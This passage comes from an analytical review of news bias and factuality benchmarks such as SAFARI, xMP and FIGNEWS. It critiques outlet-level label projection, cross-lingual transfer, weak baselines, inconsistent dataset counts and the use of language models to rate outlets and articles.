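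The behavior of right-leaning outlets probably explains part of the tilt. Broniatowski and colleagues, whose coders read the posts themselves, found that conservative political content had about four times the odds of containing a false claim (a regression coefficient of 1.37; e^1.37 ≈ 3.9). The posts covered one subject in one spring, when playing down the pandemic was a partisan cause, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. Goel and colleagues also found misinformation narratives more often in right-leaning articles. Their evidence is partly circular, because many of the narratives came from sites with bad ratings, and if those sites mostly lean right, their themes will too.

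Biased raters could produce the same tilt. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* is evidence against rater bias, but it covers NewsGuard, so it supports MBFC only indirectly.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues argue that centrist reporting is more factual by definition because MBFC includes one-sidedness in its factuality score. This could well explain why only center articles have the grade "very high". It can't explain much else, since one-sidedness is worth at most one point out of ten in the current rubric and counts against both left and right.

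MBFC's older formula for political leaning may matter more, because it counted factual accuracy and sourcing. If MBFC already used it in 2023, when Azizov and colleagues collected their data, a bad factual record would itself have pushed an outlet away from the center. That would help explain why no center article is rated "mixed" or worse, but not why the "low" articles are all on the right.

The zeros most likely result from the choice of outlets. Azizov and colleagues left out left-center and right-center outlets to keep the categories distinct. In their outlet-level data, 279 of the 413 right-leaning English outlets are right-center, and these probably include many of the more reliable ones. The exclusion removed a similar share of left-leaning outlets (567 of 826), so it would create a gap between the sides only if moderation and reliability are more strongly correlated on the right.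 They also dropped outlets with fewer than 100 articles, and the grade "mostly factual", which 166 English outlets have, doesn't appear in the article data. The table counts articles, not outlets, so a few websites that publish a lot could account for most of the 12,937 articles rated "low".

Whatever the mix, the zeros in the table cannot hold for individual articles, because right-leaning outlets publish accurate reports every day, including AP wire copy. A benchmark builder who wants a model to distinguish politics from accuracy needs examples in the empty cells, and copying outlet ratings from this selection of outlets won't supply them. Until such examples are available, a study should at least report scores separately for left, center and right, next to the percentages in the table's last column.

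### When an outlet rating is enough

Outlet ratings are defensible for estimating what kind of news a group of people sees. Luehring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) argue in a conference summary, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, that rating sources is easier than judging individual items, works at scale, and better reflects people's overall information diets because it includes grey-area content. Errors on single articles matter less when the result is an average over thousands of articles.

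Even then, the share of links to unreliable outlets differs from the share of false content. At Broniatowski and colleagues' rates of 24% and 7%, a person who sees 20 posts with "not credible" links out of 100 can expect about 10 false posts (0.24 × 20 + 0.07 × 80), more than half of them among the other 80. A person who sees 60 posts with such links out of 100 can expect about 17. The rating puts the two people in the right order, but the second sees only 1.7 times as much false content, despite seeing three times as many posts with "not credible" links.

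Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) warn in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* that yes-or-no trustworthiness labels are particularly likely to make results invalid. Keeping the 0–100 score avoids treating an outlet that scores 59 the same as one that scores 5.

An outlet's record is also useful when a claim is too new to have been checked. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason for rating outlets in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*. Readers are right to suspect a startling story from a site with a long history of fabrications, but that is a reason to check the story, and labelling it "false" in a dataset because of its source skips the check. If 24% of such stories are false, labelling them all false would be wrong about three times out of four.

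Judging an outlet by its articles is just as risky when there are few of them. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a system that rated 11 of 91 test websites incorrectly. The system had only one article from each of three of these websites, including Fox News, and it rated two of the three highly credible although they were labelled as having low credibility.

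### Checking the claims instead

The alternative is to check what each article claims. A checker lists the factual claims, leaving out opinions and predictions, then looks for evidence on each one and records a verdict with its source. The article's label depends heavily on the rule for combining these verdicts. When *NewsBench* checked AI answers this way, only 0.85% of ChatGPT's claims were false, but 8.9% of its answers contained at least one false claim. A dataset should therefore keep the verdicts on individual claims so that other researchers can apply a different rule.

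The main difficulty in fact-checking individual articles is the labour required. According to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), more than 400 fact-checking organisations worldwide produce only about 110,000 checks a year. *SAFARI* has 189,347 articles with factuality labels. If each article contained ten claims, those organisations would need about 17 years to check every claim.

Existing fact checks cover too few outlets to supply factuality labels for articles. *CRED-1* (2026) lists 2,672 low-credibility websites, and Google's database of fact checks has entries for only 67 of them (2.5%). Five of those 67 account for 115 of the 332 checked claims. Fact-checkers also choose claims that seem doubtful or important, so a dataset built from their verdicts contains a far higher share of falsehoods than the news does and hardly any routine reports.

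Ready-made datasets of checked claims need inspection too. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets* (2024) surveyed more than 75 misinformation datasets and examined the quality of 36 that focus on claims. It found that scoring generative models by accuracy and F1 against the given labels could lead to invalid conclusions. For instance, a model that searches the web may be marked wrong because it found better evidence than the original checker had.

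A test set of a few hundred articles is still feasible. If each of 300 articles has ten claims and each claim takes 15 minutes to check, one checker needs 750 hours, compared with 25 hours to judge the same articles' leaning. Checkers should work without the outlet's name where they can, and mark misleading headlines and missing context separately, since a story like the one about the doctor could pass every check on its individual claims. It also makes sense to sample equally from each combination of outlet leaning and factuality grade, including right-leaning outlets rated "high" and left-leaning ones rated "low". The results would show what share of articles from outlets with each grade are false, which anyone who copies factuality ratings onto articles needs to know.

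## Moving labels and classifiers into other languages

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from English-language news, most of it American. Researchers who want a benchmark in other languages usually keep MBFC's ratings, collect articles from the foreign outlets it has rated, and test a classifier trained on English. A low score can then mean that the classifier performs poorly in the new language, or that the American labels don't fit the new country's politics because "left" and "right" mean something different in, for example, Poland. Better language models can fix only the first problem.

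### Left and right in other countries

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Left vs. Right Bias* lists the policy positions used to judge editorial bias, including positions on gun rights, voter ID laws, the Affordable Care Act and taxpayer funding for Planned Parenthood. An outlet is rated left or right if it favours almost all the policies on that side, and left-center or right-center if it favours more policies from one side than the other. Media Bias/Fact Check warns that the list reflects an American perspective and may not suit every country. According to its current methodology, it has reduced the influence of the US political spectrum but still tailors its ratings mainly to US politics.

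This list is of little use for rating a German newspaper. Voter ID is hardly a partisan issue in Germany, where everyone has an identity card, and a conservative German paper may well support universal health insurance and strict gun laws, which are both on the left side of the list.

The property missing here is called measurement invariance. A score has it if it means the same thing in every group that receives it. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists place their own country's parties on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), shows how it can fail. No real party is on the list in two countries, so the organisers added three invented parties for every expert to place. One of them, Party C, supports welfare policies within a market economy and public investment in education and health. In *A global scale of economic left-right party positions*, De la Cerda, Bakker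 and colleagues (2023) found that US experts placed Party C considerably further left than experts in Europe, Latin America, Australia and Israel did. All the experts read the same description, so the difference must come from where they think the center is.

The researchers used the invented parties to correct for this. Their model is

Y = α + βX

where X is a party's true position, Y is where an expert places it, α is how far the expert shifts the whole scale, and β is how much the expert stretches it. An expert with an α of −1 and a β of 1 will put a party that belongs at 5 at 4. Because all the experts placed the same three invented parties, the model can estimate α and β for each expert and remove their effect from the scores for real parties.

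The correction changed party positions little overall. The correlation between raw and corrected positions was 0.98 across 428 parties in 47 countries, and 0.992 in the published version, *A global scale of economic left-right party positions* (2025). So country experts can place parties on a common economic scale reasonably well. The correlation is weaker evidence for the United States, which supplies so few of the parties that even a large shift in their positions would hardly lower it. The correction did move the US parties to the right. The published version also reports meaningful changes for individual parties and advises caution when comparing regions.

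Economic leaning is also easier to carry across countries than social leaning. Bakker, Jolly and Polk report in *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions* that different issues form the core of the socio-cultural dimension in different European Union countries. Social values make up 35% of an MBFC leaning score, the same share as economics.

Economic and social positions don't always go together either. On economic policy, France's far-right party is slightly to the left of its centrist one, according to the Chapel Hill data in Not-Ship's *What unites the right*. Suppose MBFC reviews an American outlet and a French one, and gives both +7.5 for social values, +5 for news reporting and +7.5 for editorials. The American outlet supports low taxes and gets +5 for economics. The French one backs the far right, supports a generous welfare state and gets −2.5. Their totals are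 6.25 and 3.6, so MBFC would label the American outlet "right" and the French one "right-center", although French readers would place it firmly on the right.

The left–right scale may not work at all in some countries. In *Comparing Left-Right and Progressive-Conservative Ideology Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, Clancy and Huang of the Pew Research Center say the center has been unable to measure political alignment in some of the countries it surveys because the left–right construct doesn't apply there.

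### SAFARI's languages, models and voting

*SAFARI* carries MBFC's labels across languages. In its May 2026 review of the field, *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* still used *SAFARI* as its reference for cross-lingual techniques.

Azizov and colleagues collected outlet ratings between July and September 2023, then spent two months collecting articles, the oldest from 2012. The outlet-level part of their dataset has 1,960 outlets with a leaning label and up to 30 front-page articles from each. The outlets cover ten languages, but all but 84 publish in English.

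For the article-level part, an outlet needed at least 100 articles in its archive. Hebrew, Japanese and Arabic dropped out, and Azizov and colleagues added Polish, Bulgarian and Persian to keep the total at ten languages. They also excluded every left-center and right-center outlet. This affects the other languages much more than English, because 56 of the 84 non-English outlets are in those two categories. Only 28 outlets remain for nine languages, and five of them are labelled "right".

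Azizov and colleagues did all of the training in English. They fine-tuned four models (mBERT, XLM-R, mDeBERTa and DistilmBERT) and set aside 10,000 English articles for development. They tested the models on three sets of articles: 28,180 in English with labels projected from MBFC, 17,456 in English from AllSides, and 47,489 in the other nine languages. For whole outlets, they added a fifth model, mBART.

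The models processed at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article. The average article has 1,000 words, so they processed no more than about half of it. They probably processed even less of the non-English articles, because multilingual models tend to split non-English words into more tokens than English ones.

The system then combined the models' predictions by voting. In hard voting, each model predicts one label and the most common label wins. In soft voting, the system averages the probabilities that the models give each label. Suppose three models each give an article a 45% chance of being left and a 40% chance of being center, while the fourth gives 5% for left and 90% for center. Hard voting produces "left" by three votes to one, but soft voting produces "center", which averages 52.5% against 35% for "left". To rate an outlet, the system also votes across the outlet's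 articles.

### What the scores show

The table shows the system with the highest weighted F1 in each test. The last column is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, calculated from the published label counts.

| Test | F1 | Accuracy | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaning of articles (3 steps)** | | | |
| English, projected labels | 82.62 | 82.59% | 38.1% (both English sets) |
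| English, AllSides labels | 70.01 | 69.97% | 38.1% (both English sets) |
| Nine other languages | 63.09 | 63.57% | 47.3% |
| **Leaning of outlets (5 steps)** | | | |
| English | 84.96 | 84.92% | 34.0% |
| Other languages | 32.12 | 39.58% | 39.3% |
| **Factuality of outlets (6 steps)** | | | |
| English | 83.20 | 83.19% | 61.0% |
| Other languages | 40.76 | 50.01% | 41.0% |

The leaning classifier for whole outlets doesn't transfer at all by this measure. A program that labeled every foreign outlet "left-center" would be about as accurate as the best model, although the model's F1 is higher because it correctly identifies some outlets in other categories. The comparison is approximate because the published accuracies don't match a test set of 84 outlets. The individual models' scores look like fractions of 96 (38 ÷ 96 = 39.58%), and the voting systems' scores look like fractions of 101. The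 models may therefore have been tested on a different list of outlets from the published one.

Azizov and colleagues blame the drop on differences in vocabulary, syntax, grammar and culture, and on models that overfit to patterns specific to English. These explanations are plausible, but they didn't test any of them. They also acknowledge that the US political spectrum doesn't apply everywhere, and plan to use categories better suited to each region.

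The AllSides result suggests that language may be a smaller part of the problem than it looks. F1 falls by 12.6 points from one English test set to another, and by only another 6.9 from AllSides to the other nine languages. The label mix differs between the sets, so these numbers don't exactly measure the effect of each step, but a good part of the drop from 83 to 63 could occur without a change of language.

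Azizov and colleagues attribute the lower AllSides score to the quality of its labels, which they consider more accurate and detailed than projected ones. That explanation is doubtful if AllSides' article labels are themselves inherited from outlets. In their own check, about 94% of AllSides' labels also matched MBFC's, and labels that differ for 6% of articles can lower a model's accuracy by only about 6 points, so label quality can't explain the whole gap. AllSides' archive probably includes many moderate outlets of the kind left out of the training data, and those are harder to classify, which could explain the rest.

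### Why the English scores are so high

*SAFARI*'s score of 82.62 is the stranger result. Azizov and colleagues state that the test sets contain no articles from outlets that the models saw in training. But on Baly and colleagues' corpus, BERT had a macro F1 of 80.19 on familiar outlets and 35.53 on unseen ones, so *SAFARI*'s score looks more like a result for familiar outlets.

This result may have ordinary explanations. *SAFARI* has more training articles than Baly and colleagues' corpus, and probably more training outlets, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised styles. Leaving out the moderate outlets also makes the categories easier to tell apart. Some "unseen" sites may also share an owner, and articles or templates, with sites in the training data.

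It's also possible that the split wasn't by outlet. The development set has exactly 10,000 articles each for leaning and factuality. Whole outlets would rarely add up to a round number, so somebody must have either trimmed the set or drawn individual articles. The description of the split also mentions stratified sampling to keep the mix of labels constant, which is easier to do with articles than with whole outlets. None of this is proof. Azizov and colleagues release the outlets' addresses, their labels and instructions for downloading the articles, so another team could collect the data again, split it strictly by outlet and check whether the score is still as high.

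Whether the model had already seen the English test outlets also matters for the other languages, because foreign articles almost always come from outlets that are new to it. If it had seen them, the drop from 83 to 63 compares familiar outlets in English with unfamiliar ones elsewhere, so it is weak evidence about the effect of language.

The published mean absolute errors can't help settle this. The best English system has a published error of 0.112, but it labels 17.4% of articles wrongly. Each wrong label is at least one step out, so the mean absolute error, measured in whole steps, must be at least 0.174.

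### One label per language

The biggest flaw is in the non-English test set. The table shows how many articles have each label and, in brackets, how many outlets have that label and language in *SAFARI*'s own outlet-level table.

| Language | Left | Center | Right | Share with the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,168 (1) | 4,281 (2) | 1,720 (0) | 46.7% |
| French | 1,680 (2) | 4,102 (2) | 2,243 (0) | 51.1% |
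| German | 1,200 (0) | 2,840 (5) | 1,020 (1) | 56.1% |
| Italian | – | – | 5,672 (1) | 100% |
| Polish | – | – | 5,000 (not listed) | 100% |
| Russian | – | – | 3,980 (0) | 100% |
| Persian | – | – | 2,833 (not listed) | 100% |
| Bulgarian | – | 4,860 (not listed) | – | 100% |
| Hindi | 2,890 (3) | – | – | 100% |

Six of the nine languages have only one label each. Every Italian, Polish, Russian and Persian article is labeled "right", every Bulgarian one "center" and every Hindi one "left". These six languages account for 25,235 of the 47,489 test articles, or 53%.

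A baseline that gives every article the most common label in its language, without using the text, would be right about all 25,235 articles in the single-label languages and about 11,223 of the Spanish, French and German ones. That makes 36,458 correct answers, or 76.8%, compared with 63.6% for the best model. The baseline's weighted F1 would be about 76, compared with the model's 63.

This guesser has an unfair advantage over Azizov and colleagues' models because it draws on the test labels. The models were trained only on English, so they couldn't learn that Italian predicts the label "right" in this dataset. The comparison shows that an article's language predicts its label better than the models do, which is a weakness of the test set and not evidence that the models are bad. A model fine-tuned on some of the foreign articles and tested on the rest could learn this shortcut and score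 very well by recognising that an article is in Polish, for example.

Accuracy in a single-label language doesn't show whether a classifier can tell labels apart. One that called every text "right" would score perfectly in Italian. Only Spanish, French and German have more than one label, but Azizov and colleagues don't report scores by language, and we can infer little about these three from the overall score. The best model classified 63.6% of all articles correctly, or roughly 30,190. If it got every article in the six single-label languages correct, it got only 22% of the Spanish, French and German ones, which is worse than picking labels at random. If it got all the Spanish, French and German articles correct, it got only 31% of the others. The truth is presumably somewhere in between.

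Azizov and colleagues list the shortage of labels as a limitation and attribute it to a lack of rated sources. Their decision to exclude left-center and right-center outlets made the shortage much worse. In Italian, for instance, their outlet-level table has a single outlet labelled "right", along with two left-center outlets, two "least biased" ones and one right-center one.

Some article labels also don't match the outlet counts. The German data include 1,200 articles labelled "left", but the outlet-level table has no left-leaning German outlet. The Spanish, French and Russian data include right-leaning articles, but the table has no right-leaning outlet in any of these languages. These labels cover 9,143 articles, or 19% of the test set. The builders may have added outlets later, as they must have done for Polish, Bulgarian and Persian, or counted some right-center outlets as "right".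 Readers can't tell where the labels came from without the list of outlets.

The counts that do match are tiny. The 5,672 Italian articles appear to come from one website, and so do the 3,168 left-leaning Spanish ones. If MBFC misjudged the Italian website, 12% of the labels in the multilingual test would be wrong.

### Factuality counts that don't add up

The leaning counts agree with the stated total of 186,305 articles, but the factuality counts don't. The factuality rows for the ten languages sum to 185,515, while the total below them is 189,347.

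The test set has a larger discrepancy. The nine non-English rows sum to 89,328 articles, but the table of data splits lists 54,527 for the multilingual factuality test. The difference, 34,801, is exactly the number of right-leaning English articles in the leaning half of the same table. This could be a coincidence, but it's the kind of match a spreadsheet error would produce. Spanish and Polish also have the same number of "mixed" articles (6,168), and all 2,890 Hindi articles are labeled "very high" in factuality, although the outlet-level table contains no Hindi outlet with that grade.

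The best model is 67.7% accurate on factuality in the other languages. If the row counts are right, always guessing each language's most common grade would get 69.0%, so the factuality test has the same weakness as the leaning test. If they are wrong, the 67.7% means little, because nobody outside the project can calculate a baseline to compare it with.

### More languages, fewer outlets each

*A Cross-Lingual Media Profiling Model for Detecting Factuality and Political Bias* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers many more languages. Its dataset, xMP, contains about 117,000 articles from 242 outlets in 34 languages other than English. It also uses MBFC's ratings, but the task is to rate the outlet, as in the outlet-level part of *SAFARI*. It keeps the finer categories, seven for leaning and six for factuality, so it doesn't discard the moderate outlets.

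The way they found the outlets also means that MBFC's ratings may not fit some of them. They took 5,398 outlets from MBFC, excluded those in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and used language detection to find 123 that didn't publish in English. Adding foreign-language editions of outlets on their English list brought the number to 291, of which they could download 242. Up to 168 of the 291 were editions of outlets that also publish in English. MBFC's reviewer probably read the English edition, and the staff, audience and politics of a Turkish or Persian edition can be quite different.

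An average of seven outlets per language is also very few. French has the most, with 29, while Norwegian and Vietnamese have two each. Macedonian has only 12 articles in total.

To improve transfer without foreign-language training data, Lin, Wang and colleagues developed a method that simulates other languages. It alters the numbers that represent an English article's words in three small steps, to imitate an article in a distant language. The model is trained to label both versions correctly, with a penalty if its two predictions differ. In the languages with the most data, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points for leaning and 14 for factuality.

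The final scores are still low, with accuracy averaging 21.4% for leaning and 30.2% for factuality across the 34 languages. Accuracy for leaning was 100% in Hebrew and Serbian and zero in ten languages, including Danish, Norwegian and Swedish. Each language has only a handful of outlets, so these extremes are mostly due to chance, which also affects the average because it gives each language equal weight.

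Lin, Wang and colleagues found no clear link between a language's similarity to English and their model's performance, which bears on the explanation that Azizov and colleagues gave. If grammar and vocabulary were the main obstacle, transfer should work best for English's closest relatives, but the model classified leaning more accurately in Japanese (44%), Persian (44%) and Arabic (41%) than in German (33%) or Dutch (23%). This is only a hint that politics and the choice of outlets matter more than grammar, because the samples are small and the training method may have evened out some of the linguistic differences.

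### Covering fewer countries, or reading the texts

Another approach is to cover fewer languages in more depth. A 2023 paper by España-Bonet, which HackerNoon reposted as *Multilingual coarse political stance classification of media*, built a corpus of 1.2 million newspaper articles with coarse labels for political stance and topic, and supplies models for the United States, Germany and Spain. The paper concludes that distant supervision can produce meaningful classifiers for broad political stance as long as the corpus is diverse. *SAFARI*'s Italian articles seem to come from a single outlet, so they do not meet that condition.

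A dataset for one country also lets researchers use that country's own idea of left and right. Ad Fontes Media already rates some foreign outlets on their national spectrum, and the Icelandic audit mentioned earlier took its scale from a national audience survey. Neither approach solves the problem of copying an outlet's rating onto its articles. To solve that, people have to read the articles.

The FIGNEWS project shows that annotators can judge bias in several languages at once. Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives*, collected 15,000 Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, 3,000 each in English, French, Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi. They chose the most popular posts from verified accounts at ten points in the war, so the posts in each language cover the same events. Sixteen teams with 85 annotators then judged whether posts were biased,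 and against whom. The annotators saw the text and machine translations into English and Arabic, but not the account name.

FIGNEWS is useful here because it measures how well people agree, though its labels concern sides in a war and so can't test a left–right classifier. The average kappa was 0.45 within teams and 0.22 between teams. Each team wrote its own guidelines, which explains some of the difference. The most consistent team had a kappa of 0.79 among its 21 members, but only 0.28 with the other teams. High agreement inside one well-trained group may therefore mean only that its members learned the same rules.

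The annotators couldn't see account names, but they could still see each post's language. They labeled about 52% of the Hebrew posts as biased against Palestine, compared with an average of 23% in the other languages, and 2.5% as biased against Israel, compared with 13%. Zaghouani and colleagues consider this consistent with the media of a country at war, but say that seeing Hebrew may also have primed the annotators. They suggest a future comparison in which annotators see only translations. Labels of left and right could be affected in the same way if, for example, a reader expects a Russian text to be nationalist before reading it.

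### Minimum conditions for a multilingual test set

Each language needs outlets for every label. Five per label is a sensible minimum, though even that leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a model gets either all or none of an outlet's articles right, the margin of error depends on the number of outlets, not the number of articles. For a model with a true accuracy of 60%, the margin is about 25 points either way with 15 outlets and about 12 points with 60. A benchmark with four languages and 60 outlets in each would be more informative than one with 34 languages and seven outlets in each.

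If a language doesn't have enough rated outlets for this, it's better to leave it out of the headline score than to represent it with thousands of articles from one website. Using equal numbers of articles per label in each language would also help, since guessing from the language alone would then be right a third of the time.

Researchers should calculate scores separately for each language, compare them with the accuracy of always choosing that language's most common label, and only then average the scores. In *SAFARI*, that baseline is 46.7% for Spanish, 51.1% for French and 56.1% for German. The average should exclude languages with only one label.

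Two easy controls would help explain a low score. Researchers can translate the foreign test articles into English and run the classifier again. If the score rises a lot, the problem was the language, and if it barely changes, the problem is the outlets, the politics or the labels. Researchers can also test the classifier on English-language newspapers from India or Ireland, which changes the politics without changing the language.

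Finally, the labels should come from people who know the country, not just the language. A Spanish-language test may include newspapers from both Madrid and Buenos Aires, and a reader from one city may misjudge the politics of the other. Each article needs two local raters who don't see the outlet's name. Labeling a set of 300 articles would take the 50 hours estimated earlier, so nine languages with one country each would take 450 hours.

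Local raters will use their own national scales, which is right for judging whether an article leans left by German standards but not for comparing Germany with the United States. To make the scales comparable, raters in every country could also label the same 20 or so articles, translated and stripped of names that give away their origin, much as the Chapel Hill survey uses invented parties. If American raters place these articles further left than German raters do, researchers can estimate the difference and correct for it, or at least report it beside the scores.

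## Asking a language model to do the rating

Labelling test sets in nine languages would take local raters about 450 hours. A language model can produce as many labels in an afternoon, so researchers have tested whether it could replace the raters.

Researchers have used two procedures. In one, the model rates an outlet from only its name or web address. In the other, it rates an article with the outlet's name removed. For the AP's earthquake report from Panama, a good rating would be "right" for the outlet, washingtonexaminer.com, and "not political" for the text. A high score on rating outlets is therefore weak evidence that a model can rate articles.

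### Rating an outlet from its name

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 the web addresses of 5,877 outlets that MBFC had rated. Without internet access, the model had to place each outlet on a seven-step scale from far left to far right, or return −1 if it could not. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with MBFC's, so the two put the outlets in nearly the same order.

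However, GPT-4 returned no rating for about two-thirds of the outlets. The paper gives the sample size as 5,877, but the correlation can only describe the roughly 2,000 outlets that GPT-4 rated. The model tended to skip outlets that MBFC places in the center. This probably raised the correlation, because telling a far-left site from a far-right one is easier than putting three moderate newspapers in order. Among outlets that MBFC puts on the left, the correlation was only 0.12, partly because that group covers just two steps of the scale and a narrow range lowers the correlation.

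Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, did the same for reliability. The final version, published at the ACM Web Science Conference in 2025, covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave each model 7,523 web addresses and asked it to score each site from 0 to 1. They then compared the results with the combined score that Lin, Lasser and colleagues had built from six sets of ratings.

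The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with the reference. The second figure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because human raters' correlations with each other were as low as 0.32 in Lin and colleagues' comparison, and the combined score includes many values that a statistical model filled in.

Yang and Menczer also checked 200 sites by hand. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Some models failed to identify a site and rated it anyway. Among models from the same company, smaller ones made more of these errors, and larger ones more often returned no rating. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam report the same pattern for Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets.

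Asking a language model to rate outlets is of limited use because models have the least information about small or foreign outlets that no one has reviewed, and a machine rating would be most valuable for those. We don't need GPT-4 to rate the New York Times, because several organisations already do.

### Turning MBFC's criteria into questions

Mujahid and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 where each outlet stood on 16 policy areas taken from MBFC, such as abortion, taxes and voter ID. They included MBFC's definitions of the left and right positions in the prompt and told the model to treat its training data as evidence. They then joined each outlet's answers into one text, trained a classifier on 80% of the outlets to predict MBFC's label from that text, and tested it on the rest.

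The table compares the accuracy of the team's best classifiers with that of LLaMA 3 70B, which received only the outlet's name. In the last two rows, the classifiers used answers to 18 questions the team wrote itself.

| Task | Always the commonest label | LLaMA 3 70B, name only | Questions and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning, 3 steps | 42.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Leaning, 5 steps | 25.6% | 51.0% | 70.0% |
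| Factuality, 3 grades | 57.1% | 56.5% | 80.6% |

On the three-step scale, BERT reached 88.1% accuracy with the team's own questions and 93.5% with MBFC's policy areas. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that expert guidelines make the assessments more reliable. But MBFC supplied the definitions, the training labels and the labels used for testing. An accuracy of 93.5% shows that the procedure reproduces MBFC's ratings well, which it could do even if those ratings were wrong.

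The best classifiers made more mistakes on less popular outlets and on outlets outside the United States. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this to there being less about these outlets in GPT-3.5's training data. The US-centred questions may also have contributed to the mistakes on foreign outlets.

### Comparing models with the public

If researchers compare a model only with MBFC, they can't tell whether its ratings reflect MBFC's view or one that most people share. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, added surveys that report each political camp's answers separately. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B to rate 27 US and 20 German outlets by name, in English and German, and repeated every prompt ten times.

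The table gives the correlations for the US outlets. The ranges cover the three models.

| Compared with | Models, leaning | MBFC, leaning | Models, credibility | MBFC, credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBFC | 0.83 to 0.85 | – | 0.80 to 0.84 | – |
| Democrats | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Independents | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.85 | −0.05 to 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Republicans | 0.67 to 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.24 to −0.01 | −0.47 |

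Everyone roughly agrees on which outlets lean left and which lean right, so a model can match MBFC's leaning ratings without having learned anything from MBFC. This is even clearer in Germany, where the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.97 with MBFC and at least 0.89 with each of seven political camps.

Credibility is more informative because the camps disagree about it, and the models' credibility ratings are much closer to MBFC's than to those of any part of the US public. But the models' correlations with the US public on credibility need checking. The study marks correlations as low as 0.23 as statistically significant, which is impossible with 27 outlets, so the calculation probably didn't use one average per outlet as described.

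When prompts were repeated with the randomness setting at zero, about 98% of Mixtral's answers matched its most common answer to the same prompt, but only 87% of GPT-OSS's did. A benchmark built from one answer per prompt will therefore contain some labels that would change if the prompt were run again.

### Rating an article with the outlet hidden

*SAFARI* includes an early zero-shot test of the second procedure, in which Azizov and colleagues gave article summaries to Mistral 7B and LLaMA 2 7B. The F1 scores for leaning ranged from 37 to 47, not far above guessing. The two models' combined score was only 3.5 points lower on the other nine languages than on English articles with projected labels. The fine-tuned models lost almost 20 points, but their English scores were higher to begin with. The summaries may have lowered the zero-shot scores by removing the loaded wording that shows where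 an article leans.

Kennedy and colleagues tested newer models on 12,000 political news articles and compared their answers with AllSides' article labels. Those labels probably come from outlet ratings, so even a careful reader might score badly against them.

Mujahid and colleagues also combined the two procedures. They gave each model an outlet's name and a summary of one of its articles, did this for five articles, and took the most common answer. This test seems to have used only 100 outlets, with almost equal numbers for each label, so its accuracies can't be compared directly with the name-only results. Averaging the recall for the three labels removes the effect of the label mix. By that measure, LLaMA 3 70B's score for leaning fell from 84.8% with the name alone to 75.1% with the articles added, while its score for factuality rose from 60.6% to 67.8%.

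If the model's ratings were based on evidence about the outlet, more evidence should have improved the leaning ratings too. The summaries may have made them worse because individual articles often don't share their outlet's leaning, which would have moved the model away from correct ratings based on the outlet's reputation. The exception is GPT-3.5, whose leaning score rose from 61.7% to 73.1%.

### Three models, three verdicts

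*An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models on roughly 22,000 BBC and Guardian articles from 2020 to 2024 about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the countries involved. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of BERT already trained to detect political bias. The prompts for DeepSeek and Gemini did not define left, center or right.

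The table shows how the models labelled the Guardian's coverage of Israel, Hamas and the Palestinian territories. The first three columns of figures are for articles published after the war began in October 2023. The last two give the percentage of right articles minus the percentage of left ones, so a negative number means the coverage leans left.

| Model | Left | Center | Right | Balance before the war | Balance during the war |
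|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.3% | 21.2% | 45.5% | −16.4 | +12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.6% | 20.0% | 11.4% | −43.6 | −57.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 32.9% | 62.2% | 4.9% | −19.1 | −28.0 |

On the same articles, the most common label is "right" for BERT, "left" for DeepSeek and "center" for Gemini. BERT's labels show the Guardian's coverage moving to the right during the war, while the other two models' labels show it moving to the left. Chandra and colleagues conclude that coverage in general shifted left, but a team that had used only BERT would have reported the opposite for the Guardian.

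Nobody labelled these articles by hand, so the study can't show which model's ratings are closest to the truth. There may not be a clear right answer, because an article about an air strike in Gaza has no obvious place on a left–right scale, and each model had to supply its own definition of that scale. The outlet also wasn't fully hidden. The BBC's notice that it is not responsible for external sites appears to have stayed in the text, since one phrase from it occurs 529 times in the 3,912 BBC articles about Russia and Ukraine.

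Narrower questions may work better. In *Evaluation of reliability criteria for news publishers with large language models*, Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) had three experts and a model annotate 352 news articles on six criteria. The model agreed well with the experts on three, including whether a text targets a person or organisation negatively. Its annotations of sensational language and bias were only fair.

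### Recall or judgement

MBFC and AllSides publish their ratings on open web pages, and companies train language models on web text. A model may therefore match MBFC's ratings because its training data included them. In that case, the match can't validate either the model or MBFC, because both sets of ratings come from MBFC.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues looked for signs of this in the short explanations the models gave with each rating. GPT-OSS's explanations mentioned MBFC 88 times and AllSides 45 times, and 1.8% of them named at least one of the study's sources. Llama's explanations named the sources four times in all, and Mixtral's never did. The researchers conclude that two of the three models were trained on the expert ratings. The mentions show that these models had learned about the rating sites, but not that they had learned any particular outlet's rating. Mixtral could also have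 been trained on the ratings, since a model can repeat a rating without naming its source.

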